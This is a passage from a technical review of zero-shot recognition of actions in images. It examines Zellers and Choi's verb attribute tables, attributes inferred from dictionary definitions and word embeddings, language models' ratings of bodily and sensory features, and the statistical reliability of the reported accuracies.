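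The formula for Krippendorff's alpha gives a more exact reading of the annotators' low median of 0.359. It compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same answers were shuffled at random. An alpha of 0.359 means that annotators disagreed 64% as much as chance would predict. For a yes-or-no attribute that gets equal numbers of each answer, two annotators would disagree by chance half the time, so this alpha corresponds to disagreement on about 32% of verbs. If 90% of the answers are "yes", chance disagreement is only 18%, and the same alpha corresponds to disagreement on about 12% of verbs. A low alpha can therefore go with fairly high raw agreement when an attribute is lopsided. In that case, though, most of the agreement is on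 the common answer, and the rare answers, which do most to single out a verb, are the doubtful ones.

Zellers and Choi attribute the disagreement to verbs whose meaning changes with context. If one annotator thinks of running a race and another of running a company, both can be careful and still give different answers. More annotators would give a better estimate of the majority view, but would not make the verb less ambiguous. Because the paper gives only the median, it doesn't show whether people agreed more about body parts than about aspectual class. The example of "open" shows why agreement need not be better for visible attributes.

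### Verbs that strain the distinction

A photograph can clearly show whether someone is using their arms, but for the verb "open", the attribute "uses the arms" is true of opening a door and false of opening one's eyes. A classifier that has one row of attribute values per verb therefore needs attributes that are both visible and stable across the verb's uses.

"Salute" has the opposite problem, because the action is visually distinct but its attributes are not. The typical military salute, with a flat hand raised to the brow, is among the most recognisable gestures. Zellers and Choi characterise "salute" as a light movement, a social act and short in duration, none of which is easy to see in a still image. Their attributes can also record that the arms and head are involved, but not that a hand touches the brow. The signature therefore omits the detail that would identify the action, and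 "wave" would probably have a similar signature.

Shopping has no characteristic movement. People stand, walk, reach and pay, all of which they also do elsewhere. Shopping is usually recognisable in a photograph from the shelves and bags, so a list of objects should work better here than a list of body movements. Its social attribute is also hard to assign, because people shop both alone and with friends, and a lone shopper in a busy store is surrounded by strangers.

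"Open" and "close" are harder still. Both are brief, usually involve the arms, and change the state of an object. The effects group records that the object changes but not in which direction, so the two verbs should have nearly the same signature. They differ only in the order of events, which neither the table nor a photograph shows.

### Attributes ordered in time

For video, an activity's signature can include the order of events. *DASZL* (Kim, Jones and colleagues, 2019) gives each attribute one of four patterns: absent, present throughout, starting during the clip, or ending during it. Entering and exiting a vehicle both involve a person and a vehicle, but the person disappears when entering and appears when exiting.

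The description specifies the order but not the moment of the change, so the system tries every possible moment and keeps the highest score. Suppose a detector gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 that a person is present in four successive frames. The pattern "present, then absent" scores highest when the change comes after the second frame, at 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.52. The best score for "absent, then present" is 0.0016. A method that averages over time could not distinguish this clip from the same clip played backwards, because both average 0.5.

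Kim and colleagues tested the value of order on videos of surgeons practising sutures. With the four patterns, their system classified 69.7% of the gestures correctly. When they changed only the signatures, recoding "starting" and "ending" as "absent", accuracy fell to 58.9%, which is fairly clean evidence that order helps.

Kim and colleagues also tried to distinguish entering a vehicle from exiting one in security footage, using ready-made detectors for people and vehicles and no labelled examples of either action. Accuracy was 85.0%, compared with 50.0% for chance. A system that matched videos to word embeddings also scored 50.0%, which they suspect is because the vectors for "entering" and "exiting" are too similar. Two networks trained on labelled examples from other cameras reached only 57.1% and 63.7%. The rule is still crude, since a person who walks behind a parked van also disappears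 next to a vehicle.

*Inferring Temporal Compositions of Actions Using Probabilistic Automata* (2020) applies the same idea to longer activities. It describes each one as an ordered sequence of simple actions, so a user can ask for an activity that has no training videos. In both methods, someone has to know the order and write it down. That is easy for entering a car, but less so for "shop", which has no fixed sequence.

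### Drawing the action instead of describing it

Some actions are easy to picture but hard to put into words. *Visual Abstraction for Zero-Shot Learning*, a short account by Antol, Zitnick and Parikh of their 2014 paper *Zero-Shot Learning via Visual Abstraction*, gives the example of two people dancing, which one could describe only by listing the positions and angles of many body parts. They asked crowd workers to draw it instead. The workers saw two clip-art figures in random poses and a phrase such as "A is dancing with B", then moved the limbs and chose expressions, gaze directions and genders to match the phrase.

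The system converts each drawing into 765 numbers, which include joint angles and points of contact between the figures. A classifier trained on these numbers labels real photographs. The test had 60 verb phrases and 3,172 photographs. Even one drawing per phrase gave results several times better than chance, and the gains levelled off at about 20 drawings. People chose the correct phrase only 52% of the time. Some phrases differ only in direction, such as "running to" and "running away from".

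The drawings avoid the need for abstract attributes because the annotator supplies the visual pattern directly. A drawing of a salute would include the hand at the brow. But the method needs several drawings for every new verb, whereas a table needs only one row. It also needs the poses of the people in the real photographs, which human annotators or an automatic pose detector must supply. The method suits only actions that a pose can express. Two clip-art figures without props would convey little about "shop", and a single drawing cannot show whether a door is opening or closing.

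### Detection against coverage

Verbs generally seem to have less stable visual patterns than nouns. *Quantifying the Roles of Visual, Linguistic, and Visual-Linguistic Complexity in Verb Acquisition* (Zhou, Tarr and Yurovsky, 2023) compared photographs of 210 verbs and 210 nouns, using features from a network trained without category labels. It measured how far each word's images lay from that word's average image and from the averages of other words. Images of the same verb were more spread out than images of the same noun, and different verbs were closer together than different nouns. Both differences were highly significant.

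Some of the extra spread may come from how the pictures were cropped. A noun's crop contained one object, while a verb's crop contained everyone and everything taking part, so more could vary. But a recognition system faces the same situation, since a picture of someone riding has to include whatever they are riding.

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether verbs that are similar in text look similar in images. With one image and one passage of text per word, the match was weaker for verbs than for nouns. When they used 20 passages per word and averaged eight images of each verb, the match for verbs was nearly as strong as for nouns, measured relative to random pairings of words and images. This suggests that images of many verbs do share visual features, but that finding them takes several examples. An unseen verb has no examples to average, so the system has to rely on patterns learned from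 other verbs.

Visible attributes are easier to learn from other verbs than abstract ones, but each set covers a limited range of actions. Liu and colleagues wrote separate lists for separate video collections, and the object-based methods fail on many exercises. The 24 attributes of Zellers and Choi apply to more than a thousand verbs, from "sleep" to "shop", but many of them are visible only indirectly in a picture.

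The most visible attributes alone could not distinguish all 96 verbs in the test. The five yes-or-no attributes for body parts allow only 32 combinations. Adding the five possible values for motion raises the number to 160, but many verbs would still share a combination. The abstract attributes can separate some of these verbs, provided that the image contains some evidence for them.

It is unknown how much the visible and abstract attributes each contribute to recognition. Zellers and Choi (2017) tested their 24 attributes only as a complete set, and never removed one group at a time from the image classifier. The nearest evidence is from Liu and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 72% to 64% when they removed five of their hand-written attributes. But that was ordinary recognition, with labelled videos of all 21 actions, and the loss largely disappeared when they added attributes discovered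 from the videos. Their list also had no abstract attributes, such as duration or aspectual class, to compare with the bodily ones. Removing each group in turn would help, but it could understate the value of groups that overlap. For example, achievements are brief by definition, so duration could partly make up for the loss of aspectual class. Testing each group alone as well would show how much of its information the others duplicate.

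## Inferring a verb's attributes from definitions and word embeddings

Every new verb needs a row in the attribute table, and filling a row by hand means asking annotators 24 questions about the verb. Zellers and Choi instead trained models on verbs that people had already annotated, then used them to predict the attributes of other verbs from dictionary definitions, word embeddings or both.

### What each kind of text offers

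A dictionary definition is written for people who already know the language, so it can leave out what they know about the action. For example, a dictionary might define "swig" as "to drink in large gulps", without mentioning a mouth, hand or bottle, because readers know how people drink. A word embedding is learned from many uses of the word, so the vector for "swig" should reflect the things that people swig, even if no sentence in the training text explains the verb.

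Definitions and embeddings could complement each other. "Sip" and "gulp" occur with much the same drinks, so their vectors may be close together, but their definitions probably contain words such as "small" and "quickly" that distinguish them. GloVe also has only one vector per spelling, so its vector for "shop" mixes the verb with the noun. Zellers and Choi, by contrast, used only definitions that the dictionaries label as verb senses. Embeddings should do better on properties reflected in sentence structure, such as whether an object usually follows the verb.

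### From a word vector to attribute values

The simplest model is logistic regression on the 300 numbers of the verb's GloVe vector. For a yes-or-no attribute $k$, it estimates the probability that verb $v$ has the attribute as

$$\hat{y}_{v,k} = \sigma\big(\mathbf{U}^{(k)} f(x_v)\big),$$

where $x_v$ is the text information about the verb and $f$ turns it into a list of numbers (here, the GloVe vector). $\mathbf{U}^{(k)}$ holds one learned weight per number, and $\sigma$ converts the weighted sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. If an attribute has five possible values, each value has its own weights, and a softmax turns the five sums into probabilities.

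Zellers and Choi trained on 1,313 verb templates, tuned on 81 and tested on 316. They split the templates by verb, so "put" and "put up" were always in the same set. Adding layers to the model did not improve it.

They also tried retrofitting, which adds knowledge from a lexicon to finished embeddings. Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, start from the original vectors $o_i$ and a lexicon's links between related words. They look for new vectors $r_i$ that minimise

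$$\sum_i a_i\,\|r_i - o_i\|^2 \;+\; \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} b_{ij}\,\|r_i - r_j\|^2,$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of words linked to word $i$.

The first sum keeps each word near its original vector, and the second pulls linked words together. Faruqui and colleagues set $a_i$ to 1 and $b_{ij}$ to one divided by the word's number of links. Each update then moves a word to the midpoint between its original vector and the average of its neighbours' current vectors. If one number in the vector for "swig" is 0.2, and the linked words "drink" and "gulp" have 0.6 and 0.8 in that position, the update changes the 0.2 to 0.45. The neighbours move too, and the vectors converge after about ten rounds.

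Zellers and Choi retrofitted GloVe with three lexicons. WordNet is a hand-built database that links words to their synonyms and to more general or more specific words. The Paraphrase Database links English words that share a translation in another language. FrameNet groups words that evoke the same kind of situation. Faruqui and colleagues note that some of these groups are very broad, such as one about changes of position on a scale that includes "push", "raise" and "growth". They suspect that such groups explain why FrameNet sometimes made embeddings worse in their tests, which compared word similarities with human judgements.

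### Reading a definition

Zellers and Choi compared three encoders for definitions. Two of them, a bag of words and a neural bag of words, ignore word order, so they cannot distinguish "to cover a cloth with paint" from "to cover paint with a cloth". The bag of words records which of 5,000 common words the definition contains, and the neural bag of words averages the GloVe vectors of the definition's words.

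The third encoder, a bidirectional gated recurrent unit (BGRU), reads the definition once forwards and once backwards. In each pass, it updates a list of 300 numbers after every word, using learned gates to control how much of the old information to keep and how much of the new word to add. The final lists from the two passes together represent the definition.

About 1,300 annotated templates are far too few to teach a network to read definitions, so Zellers and Choi first trained the BGRU on a different task, using 800,000 pairs of words and definitions from five dictionaries and the opening paragraphs of Simple Wikipedia articles. The task comes from *Learning to Understand Phrases by Embedding the Dictionary* (Hill, Cho and colleagues, 2015). Given the definition "a tall, long-necked, spotted ruminant of Africa", the network must output the embedding of "giraffe". Training uses a ranking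 loss, like that of Frome and colleagues, with a random word as the wrong answer.

Hill and colleagues tested this idea on 500 words whose definitions they had left out of training. Their recurrent network, trained with the ranking loss, ranked the right word in its top ten for 43% of the definitions. A trained bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, did so for 42%. Adding up the vectors of the words in the definition, with no training, did so for 4%. A model therefore has to learn how defining words combine, but most of what it learns does not seem to depend on their order.

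The BGRU is pretrained to turn a definition into an approximation of the word's embedding before it learns to predict attributes, so definitions and embeddings are less independent sources than they look. A definition can still add information because it describes the verb sense directly.

Most verbs have several definitions. Zellers and Choi collected 23,636, an average of 13.8 per template. Training on these alone would give verbs with many definitions more weight than verbs with few, so they repeated randomly chosen definitions until every verb had the same number. At test time, the model reads only the definition listed first, which is usually the most relevant. Zellers and Choi also tried joining all of a verb's definitions into one text for the bag-of-words encoders, but this gave worse results.

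Even after the verbs are balanced, annotations still apply to a verb as a whole rather than to each sense. If annotators gave "run" a high level of motion, the definition about running a company gets the same label during training. Such mismatches become more common further down the list of senses.

The combined model joins the BGRU's output to the verb's GloVe vector and predicts each attribute from the longer list.

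### Accuracy on 316 verb templates

Always predicting an attribute's most common value is right surprisingly often, because one value dominates in many attributes. An attribute model has to beat this baseline. The table shows the percentage of values predicted correctly by the baseline, the BGRU on definitions, logistic regression on GloVe, and the combined model.

| Attribute group | Commonest value | Definitions | GloVe | Both |
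|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 35.13 | 48.42 | 48.73 | 53.48 |
| Aspectual class | 43.67 | 51.27 | 50.32 | 56.65 |
| Body parts | 76.84 | 85.70 | 85.76 | 86.52 |
| Transitivity | 69.73 | 72.68 | 75.84 | 76.37 |
| Effects | 84.97 | 86.92 | 86.52 | 88.24 |
| Duration | 76.58 | 76.90 | 75.00 | 76.58 |
| Social dynamics | 42.41 | 40.51 | 43.99 | 41.14 |
| Macro average | 61.33 | 66.05 | 66.60 | 68.43 |

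The macro average counts each of the seven groups equally. Motion and aspectual class provide nearly two thirds of the combined model's gain of 7.1 points. The combined model predicts the right level of motion for 169 of the 316 templates, compared with 111 for the baseline. For body parts, the error rate falls by about two fifths, from 23.2% to 13.5%.

Text predicts motion and body parts, which is encouraging because these are among the more visible attributes. Definitions and the sentences around a verb often contain words for speed, force or a part of the body. Aspectual class is almost invisible in a photograph, but it affects the words used with a verb. English speakers say that someone swam "for an hour" but climbed a hill "in an hour", and embeddings can capture such patterns. This may also explain why embeddings predict transitivity better than definitions do. Zellers and Choi suggest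 that definitions assume readers have the common sense to work out whether a verb takes an object.

Neither definitions nor word embeddings help much with predicting duration, where the baseline leaves little room for improvement. If the training verbs are distributed as unevenly as the test verbs, only about 300 of them have one of the four less common duration values. Writers also have little reason to mention how long an action such as swigging from a bottle takes.

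The loss on social dynamics is four templates out of 316, well within chance variation, since an accuracy near 50% on a test of this size has a standard error of almost three percentage points. The test also counts a prediction as wrong even if it is only one step away on the five-step social scale, and annotators often disagreed. Although the results show no reliable prediction of social dynamics, text may still contain information about them.

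Differences between the better models are also small. Retrofitting GloVe to WordNet raises its macro average from 66.60% to 68.04%, close to the combined model's 68.43%. Retrofitting to the Paraphrase Database gives 67.52%, and to FrameNet 67.42%. Even FrameNet's broad groups help, perhaps because verbs for the same kind of situation share attributes even if they differ in meaning. WordNet also supplied some of the definitions, so the combined model and the retrofitted vectors may draw on some of the same knowledge.

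Adding definitions to GloVe as a plain bag of words lowers the score to 63.15%, and the bag of words alone reaches only 62.53%. With 5,000 possible words and 1,313 training templates, a model can easily find words that happen to occur with an attribute in training but do not predict it elsewhere. The neural bag of words avoids most of this problem because words with similar meanings have similar vectors. It reaches 65.41% alone and 67.52% with GloVe.

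### Why "shop" looked solitary

The GloVe model labels shopping as a likely solitary activity. Zellers and Choi suggest that the training set had too few similar verbs. "Buy" is the obvious one, but the random split put it in the test set. Logistic regression can learn how a region of the embedding space relates to social behaviour only from annotated verbs in or near that region. Without them, the prediction for "shop" depends on weights learned from verbs for different activities.

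The dictionary-based models place "shop" halfway between solitary and social. Its definition is "to visit stores in search of merchandise or bargains", and the word "visit" may have moved the prediction towards social, although Zellers and Choi did not test this. They describe the result as only a partial correction, because the definition leaves out something readers know from experience, that people like to visit stores together.

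This example makes definitions look more useful for social predictions than they are. Across all 316 templates, the combined model gets nine fewer social values right than GloVe alone. The result for "shop" also depends heavily on how the verbs were divided, because another random division might have put "buy" in the training set. More annotated verbs would help with errors of this kind, but a definition can help only if it mentions or implies the missing fact.

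### A method designed for object attributes

Al-Halah, Tapaswi and Stiefelhagen (2016), in *Recovering the Missing Link*, had already predicted the attributes of animals and other objects from their names. Their method also uses the names of the attributes. It estimates the probability that class $c$ has attribute $a$ as

$$\sigma\big(\mathbf{v}(c)^\top \mathbf{R}_j\, \mathbf{v}(a)\big),$$

where $\mathbf{v}(c)$ and $\mathbf{v}(a)$ are the word embeddings of the two names and $\mathbf{R}_j$ is a learned matrix for a type of relation, such as "has colour" or "lives in". Compared with logistic regression, the weights for an attribute are no longer free. They come from multiplying the attribute's vector by a matrix that it shares with related attributes, so what the model learns about "black" can help with "yellow".

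With 300-dimensional vectors, each matrix would have 90,000 entries, while a typical collection of 40 classes and 80 attributes has only about 1,500 true associations to learn from. Al-Halah and colleagues therefore build all the matrices from a small set of shared, simpler components. They let training change the attribute vectors but keep the class vectors fixed, so that a new class name fits into the same space. The vectors for "big" and "small" start close together because people use the two words in similar contexts, and training pushes them apart.

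On ten unseen animals, the method reached a mean average precision of about 79, where 100 would mean that every true association ranked above every false one. Choosing the attributes whose vectors were closest to that of the animal's name reached only 41.3. Close vectors indicate that two words are related, but not that the animal has the attribute. Counting how often the two words appeared together on the web reached 41.8 with a general search engine and 50.9 with an image search. Al-Halah and colleagues suggest that image searches did better because their results are tied to visual information.

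Verb attributes have less helpful names. In everyday English, an "achievement" is a success, but Vendler's achievements include jumping. The method reached 64.96% accuracy when Zellers and Choi started it with GloVe vectors for the attribute names, below the 66.60% of plain logistic regression on GloVe. It reached 68.15% with attribute vectors learned from random starting values, and this version also had the highest accuracy of any model on social dynamics, at 45.57%. The choice of model used with the embedding therefore mattered about as much as adding definitions.

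### Bodily knowledge in word embeddings

The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms are a newer set of human ratings that covers more words and is closer to bodily experience. They contain ratings of almost 40,000 English words by 3,500 people, on a scale from 0 to 5. Each word has six ratings for the senses (including awareness of the inside of the body) and five for action with the foot or leg, hand or arm, mouth or throat, torso, and head. The five action ratings are close to the body-part attributes of Zellers and Choi, but they are graded and cover all kinds of words.

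In *Words that make SENSE*, Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the ratings of 34,110 words and phrases from their embeddings, using 70% of them for training and 15% for testing. With GloVe embeddings, the mean squared error was 0.017 on ratings rescaled to 0–1, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average. On the original scale, this reduces a typical error from about 0.84 to about 0.65 points. The improvement was statistically significant for all eleven ratings, so ordinary word embeddings contain some information about which parts of the body an action uses.

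The errors were lowest for taste and smell, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that text captures these senses well. A simpler explanation is that most words have little to do with taste or smell. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports that human ratings for these two senses are mostly below 1, so a low guess is rarely far wrong. As with duration, a model can be accurate without distinguishing many words.

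### What large language models say about movement

Large language models are trained on far more text than any set of GloVe vectors, and they can answer questions about a word directly. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words. The models received almost the same instructions as the human raters, except that the question was how far "human beings" experience each concept through a sense or an action, because the models had replied that they had no body.

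Besides the eleven Lancaster ratings, the study used seven general ones, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. For each rating, it compared the agreement between a model and a person with the agreement between two people. The study counted a model as reaching the human level if there was no evidence that it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other. Models reached this level in 16 of 28 cases for the general ratings, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement.

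All six successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on images as well as text. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, trained on text alone, had none. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), the correlation with average human ratings for action with the foot or leg was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. For how positive or negative a word is, both correlations exceeded 0.90.

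Xu, Peng and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak results on movement. People may seldom describe bodily movements in words, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body than knowledge of colour does. They also found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on ratings closely related to vision, which suggests that images helped. But the two models also differed in other ways, so the improvement may not be due to images alone. Gemini also had visual training but had no successes on the senses or movement.

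A model that answers a direct question poorly may still have the information. Wu and colleagues took GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, trained it further on human ratings of 2,358 words, and tested it on 1,572 others. They measured whether pairs of words with similar human ratings also had similar ratings from the model. This agreement rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after the training. On seven of the eleven kinds of rating, the model's correlation with people exceeded 0.8.

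The extra training did not include the test words, so the model must already have held much of the relevant information about them. It seems to have learned how people use the rating scale and which parts of its knowledge to apply. When Wu and colleagues trained only on sensory ratings of Dutch words, agreement on movement in English still rose from 0.105 to 0.345. Training on multiple-choice questions about the senses raised it only to 0.140, so the form of the training examples matters. Because GPT-4o-mini also accepts images, this experiment does not measure what text alone can teach.

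How a question is asked makes a large difference even for newer models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract concepts such as "justice". In one experiment, the models freely listed properties for 293 nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states, social content, and word associations. For each noun, they compared how often each category appeared in the models' answers and in people's answers.

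In free listing, the best model reached an average correlation of about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between groups of people. Models gave too many word associations and too few inner states, and larger models did no better. A second experiment, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result. Models did better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including movement. The best reached about 0.76, compared with 0.87 for people, and larger models outperformed smaller ones. On the 93 words that occurred in both tasks, models reached 78.4% of the human level in rating and 31.8% in free listing.

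For an attribute table, asking about each attribute directly therefore seems better than asking for a general account of the verb. Training the model on some human-annotated verbs, as Zellers and Choi did, should also help, and the fine-tuning results support this. Neither conclusion has been tested directly on verbs. Chlapanis and colleagues used only nouns, and the Lancaster words include every part of speech. In the two models they examined most closely, both from Google's Gemma family, ratings of the senses also remained far below the human level.

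Verbs such as "run" and "open" are ambiguous on their own, and better models won't resolve the ambiguity if they are given only the word. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* provides ratings of ambiguous English words in context. An attribute table could likewise have separate rows for opening a door and opening one's eyes, but someone would then have to decide which row to use for the label "open".

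Even perfect ratings of this kind would leave out much of what a camera records. They can show that kicking and walking both use the legs, and perhaps that the legs matter more in one than in the other, but not that one leg swings forward while the other stays on the ground. Liu and colleagues' attribute "leg: up-forward motion" is closer to that level of detail. None of these studies tested whether a model can infer such an attribute from text, so their results on movement mostly concern which body part is used rather than the path it takes.

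## How much the inferred attributes helped on 96 unseen verbs

Zellers and Choi tested their text-derived attributes on imSitu photographs of the 96 unseen verbs. They predicted the attributes with the text model that combines a verb's dictionary definition with its GloVe vector.

They filled the attribute table with either gold or predicted attributes. In a third setting, they used each in turn and multiplied the resulting probabilities. The learned weights stayed the same, so any difference between gold and predicted attributes comes only from the attribute table's rows. The results table gives accuracy in per cent.

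| Information about the unseen verbs | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 1.04 | 5.20 |
| Gold attributes | 4.79 | 19.98 |
| Predicted attributes | 7.04 | 22.19 |
| Gold and predicted attributes | 7.71 | 24.90 |
| GloVe | 17.60 | 39.29 |
| GloVe and gold attributes | 18.10 | 41.46 |
| GloVe and predicted attributes | 16.75 | 40.44 |
| GloVe, gold and predicted attributes | 18.15 | 42.17 |

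Zellers and Choi also ran three earlier methods on features from the same image network. DeViSE, Frome and colleagues' ranking method, reached 16.50% top-1 and 37.56% top-5 with GloVe vectors. The other two methods, which use attributes, did worse than Zellers and Choi's classifier. Direct Attribute Prediction (DAP) reached 3.35% top-1 with gold attributes and 4.33% with predicted ones. Romera-Paredes and Torr's method reached 3.60% with gold attributes and 3.27% with predicted ones.

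### What attributes add to word embeddings

Using only predicted attributes, the classifier ranked the correct verb first almost seven times as often as random guessing would. Those attributes came entirely from text, so Zellers and Choi are right that attributes inferred from language help to recognise unseen activities.

However, GloVe alone was right 2.5 times as often. One likely reason is that a GloVe vector has 300 numbers on a continuous scale, while a row of the attribute table has 40 entries that are each +1 or −1. GloVe vectors also reflect the things people use in an action, such as the bottle in swigging, whereas none of the 24 attributes refers to a particular object. Zellers and Choi expect more attributes to raise accuracy. They did not repeat the test with GloVe vectors compressed to 40 numbers, which would show how much of the gap is due to the length of the description.

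Adding gold attributes to GloVe raised top-1 accuracy by 0.50 points and top-5 by 2.17. Adding predicted attributes lowered top-1 by 0.85 points and raised top-5 by 1.15. Perhaps attributes are better at ruling out unlikely verbs than at choosing between similar ones. For example, if GloVe ranked the true verb "dye" seventh, behind several verbs that mainly use the legs, the body-part attributes could lift it into the top five but would do little to put it ahead of "rub", which uses the same body parts. Zellers and Choi give "rub" and "dye" as an example of a mistake reasonably close to the right answer.

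The comparison with GloVe alone does not fully isolate the effect of using attributes at test time. During training, Zellers and Choi adjusted the last block of the image encoder along with the attribute and embedding weights, so including attributes may also have changed the image features. Switching off the attribute part of the combined model at test time would separate the two effects. The comparison between gold and predicted attributes within the combined model doesn't have this problem, and it shows top-1 accuracy 1.35 points lower with predicted attributes than with gold ones.

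The best result, 18.15%, required people to annotate every test verb. Alsunaidi (2023) doubts that this is a valid zero-shot set-up in *Predicting Actions in Images Using Distributed Lexical Representations*. That objection seems too strict, since zero-shot recognition originally used hand-made attribute tables as its side information. But the 18.15% does not measure what language alone can contribute. Without human annotation of the test verbs, GloVe alone reached 17.60% top-1, and adding predicted attributes lowered this to 16.75%.

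All these figures are low, partly because the photographs are hard to label even with training images. The baseline in imSitu's public code, trained on labelled images of all 504 verbs, reaches 36.76% top-1 and 63.62% top-5 accuracy with all 504 as candidates. The scoring also accepts only one verb per image. Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2026) grouped verb senses into clusters and found that each imSitu image fits around four of them, because "piloting" and "operating", for example, can describe the same picture. Alsunaidi examined 200 wrong first guesses from a system trained on all the verbs and judged 27% of them plausible descriptions of the image. If the same share of all its errors were counted as correct, its top-1 accuracy would rise from 32.5% to 50.7%.

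### Why predicted attributes did better on their own

Predicted attributes used alone beat gold ones by 2.25 points in top-1 accuracy and 2.21 in top-5. This is surprising because the text model learned from the same annotators and often disagreed with them. It matched the annotators on 81.18% of individual values in the 316 test templates, so a predicted row differs from the gold row in four or five of the 24 attributes on average. Always choosing the most common value would give about six differences.

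Zellers and Choi say that the cause remains unclear, but suggest that the annotators' labels may contain some bias that the text model corrects. This is plausible because the annotators often disagreed. A gold value for "swig" depends on a few people's reading of one word, while a predicted value also depends on what the text model learned from other verbs, such as "drink" and "gulp", so an odd judgement about one verb has less influence on it.

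The result for both sets of attributes fits this explanation. Multiplying the two probabilities for each verb gives the same ranking as adding the two tables together. For a yes-or-no attribute, the new entry is +2 or −2 if the annotators and the text model agree, and 0 if they disagree, so a disputed attribute has no effect on that verb's score. Ignoring the disputed values raised top-1 accuracy from 4.79% with the gold table to 7.71%. But accuracy would also rise if the disputed attributes were harder to see in photographs, so the gain does not prove that the annotators were wrong.

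Another possible explanation is that the predicted attributes carry some of the information in the word embedding. The text model calculates them partly from the GloVe vector, so verbs with similar vectors tend to get similar rows, including similar mistakes. These mistakes could help the image classifier. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that "swig" has the same duration as "drink" and "gulp", the rows for the three verbs become more alike, and their photographs are alike too.

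This would explain why the advantage reverses when the classifier also has GloVe vectors. The classifier then already has the information that leaks through the predicted attributes, while the gold attributes still add the annotators' independent judgements. Testing attributes inferred only from definitions would help decide between the explanations, although the definition encoder also learned to reproduce GloVe vectors before it learned attributes.

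Zellers and Choi note that Al-Halah and colleagues also found that predicted attributes worked better than gold ones with DAP. But Romera-Paredes and Torr's method did slightly better with gold attributes on the 96 verbs. Since the same two sets of attributes gave opposite results in different classifiers, the predicted attributes can't be better descriptions of the verbs in every respect.

### Sampling error

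Zellers and Choi do not give the number of test images. According to Yatskar and colleagues, the official test set of imSitu has 25,200 images, or 50 per verb. If Zellers and Choi used only this set, they had about 4,800 images of the 96 unseen verbs. They could also have used all of the roughly 24,000 images of these verbs, since they trained on none of them.

For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images, the standard error is

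$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For GloVe's 17.60%, this is 0.55 percentage points with 4,800 images and 0.25 with 24,000.

Comparing versions of the classifier requires a different calculation, because all versions were tested on the same images. The uncertainty depends on how many images only one of the two versions gets right. With 4,800 images, the 0.50-point gain from gold attributes is a net gain of 24 images. Suppose only one version is right on 10% of the images, or 480. If each of these were equally likely to favour either version, the net difference would have a standard error of √480, or about 22 images, so a gain of 24 could easily be chance. With 24,000 images and the same 10%, a 0.50-point gain would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is moderately strong evidence.

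On the same assumptions, with 4,800 images, the 0.85-point loss from using predicted attributes is 1.9 standard errors. The 2.88-point gain in top-5 accuracy from using both sets is 6.3 standard errors, so it is reliable for these verbs. The best top-1 result is only 0.05 points above the second best, a difference of two or three images.

When used alone, predicted attributes beat gold attributes by 108 images out of 4,800, which is also too large a difference to be due to chance in which images were tested. The two versions gave 568 correct answers in total, so at most 568 images were classified correctly by only one of them. The standard error of the difference is therefore at most 24 images, and the difference is at least 4.5 times that.

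### One random split of the verbs

These calculations treat the 96 verbs as fixed, so they estimate how the results would change with other photographs of those verbs, but not with 96 other verbs. Photographs of the same verb tend to be classified correctly or incorrectly together because they share one row of the table and one word vector. For example, a bad vector for "swig" can harm the results for all 50 of its images.

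Alsunaidi's experiments suggest how large this uncertainty is. He trained a network to predict the word embedding of an image's verb, and chose the verb with the nearest embedding. On Zellers and Choi's 96 verbs, this reached 16.85% top-1 and 37.45% top-5, close to their result for DeViSE. He then kept the 463 imSitu verbs with enough images of people, divided them at random into seven groups, and used each group once as the unseen verbs. Average accuracy was 17.92% top-1 (with a standard deviation of 2.10 points across groups) and 41.39% top-5 (3.10 points).

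Each group had about 15,500 images, so sampling images alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points in top-1 accuracy. Almost all of the 2.10-point standard deviation therefore comes from which verbs were unseen. A test on about 330 independent images would be expected to vary by the same amount. With 96 unseen verbs instead of 66 or 67, the standard deviation should fall to about 1.75 points, still three times the 0.55 points calculated from 4,800 images.

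Part of this uncertainty cancels when two methods are tested on the same verbs, since a hard set of verbs lowers both scores. But attributes may also raise accuracy on some verbs and lower it on others. If their effect had a standard deviation of 10 points across verbs, the average effect over 96 verbs would have a standard error of about 1 point, twice the gain from gold attributes. Zellers and Choi do not report results for each verb, so the actual standard error is unknown.

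Accuracy on an individual verb can change drastically from one test set to another. Alsunaidi also drew seven random test sets independently, so some verbs appeared in more than one. "Barbecuing" scored 0.79%, 70.36% and 67.59% in its three appearances, while "jumping" scored 71.06% and 70.64%. He explains the variation mainly by the training verbs. The competing labels also changed between sets, so a verb could score badly because a similar label was among the candidates.

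To see how much the choice of test verbs can matter, Alsunaidi grouped the 463 verbs into 67 clusters with similar embeddings. Average top-1 accuracy over ten runs was 20.36% when he tested on one verb from each cluster and left its relatives in training, but 10.94% when he put whole clusters into the test set. Whole clusters are harder because the system has trained on no related verbs and must choose between similar labels. Zellers and Choi's test set includes at least one pair of similar verbs, "shop" and "buy".

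### Labels that attract too many images

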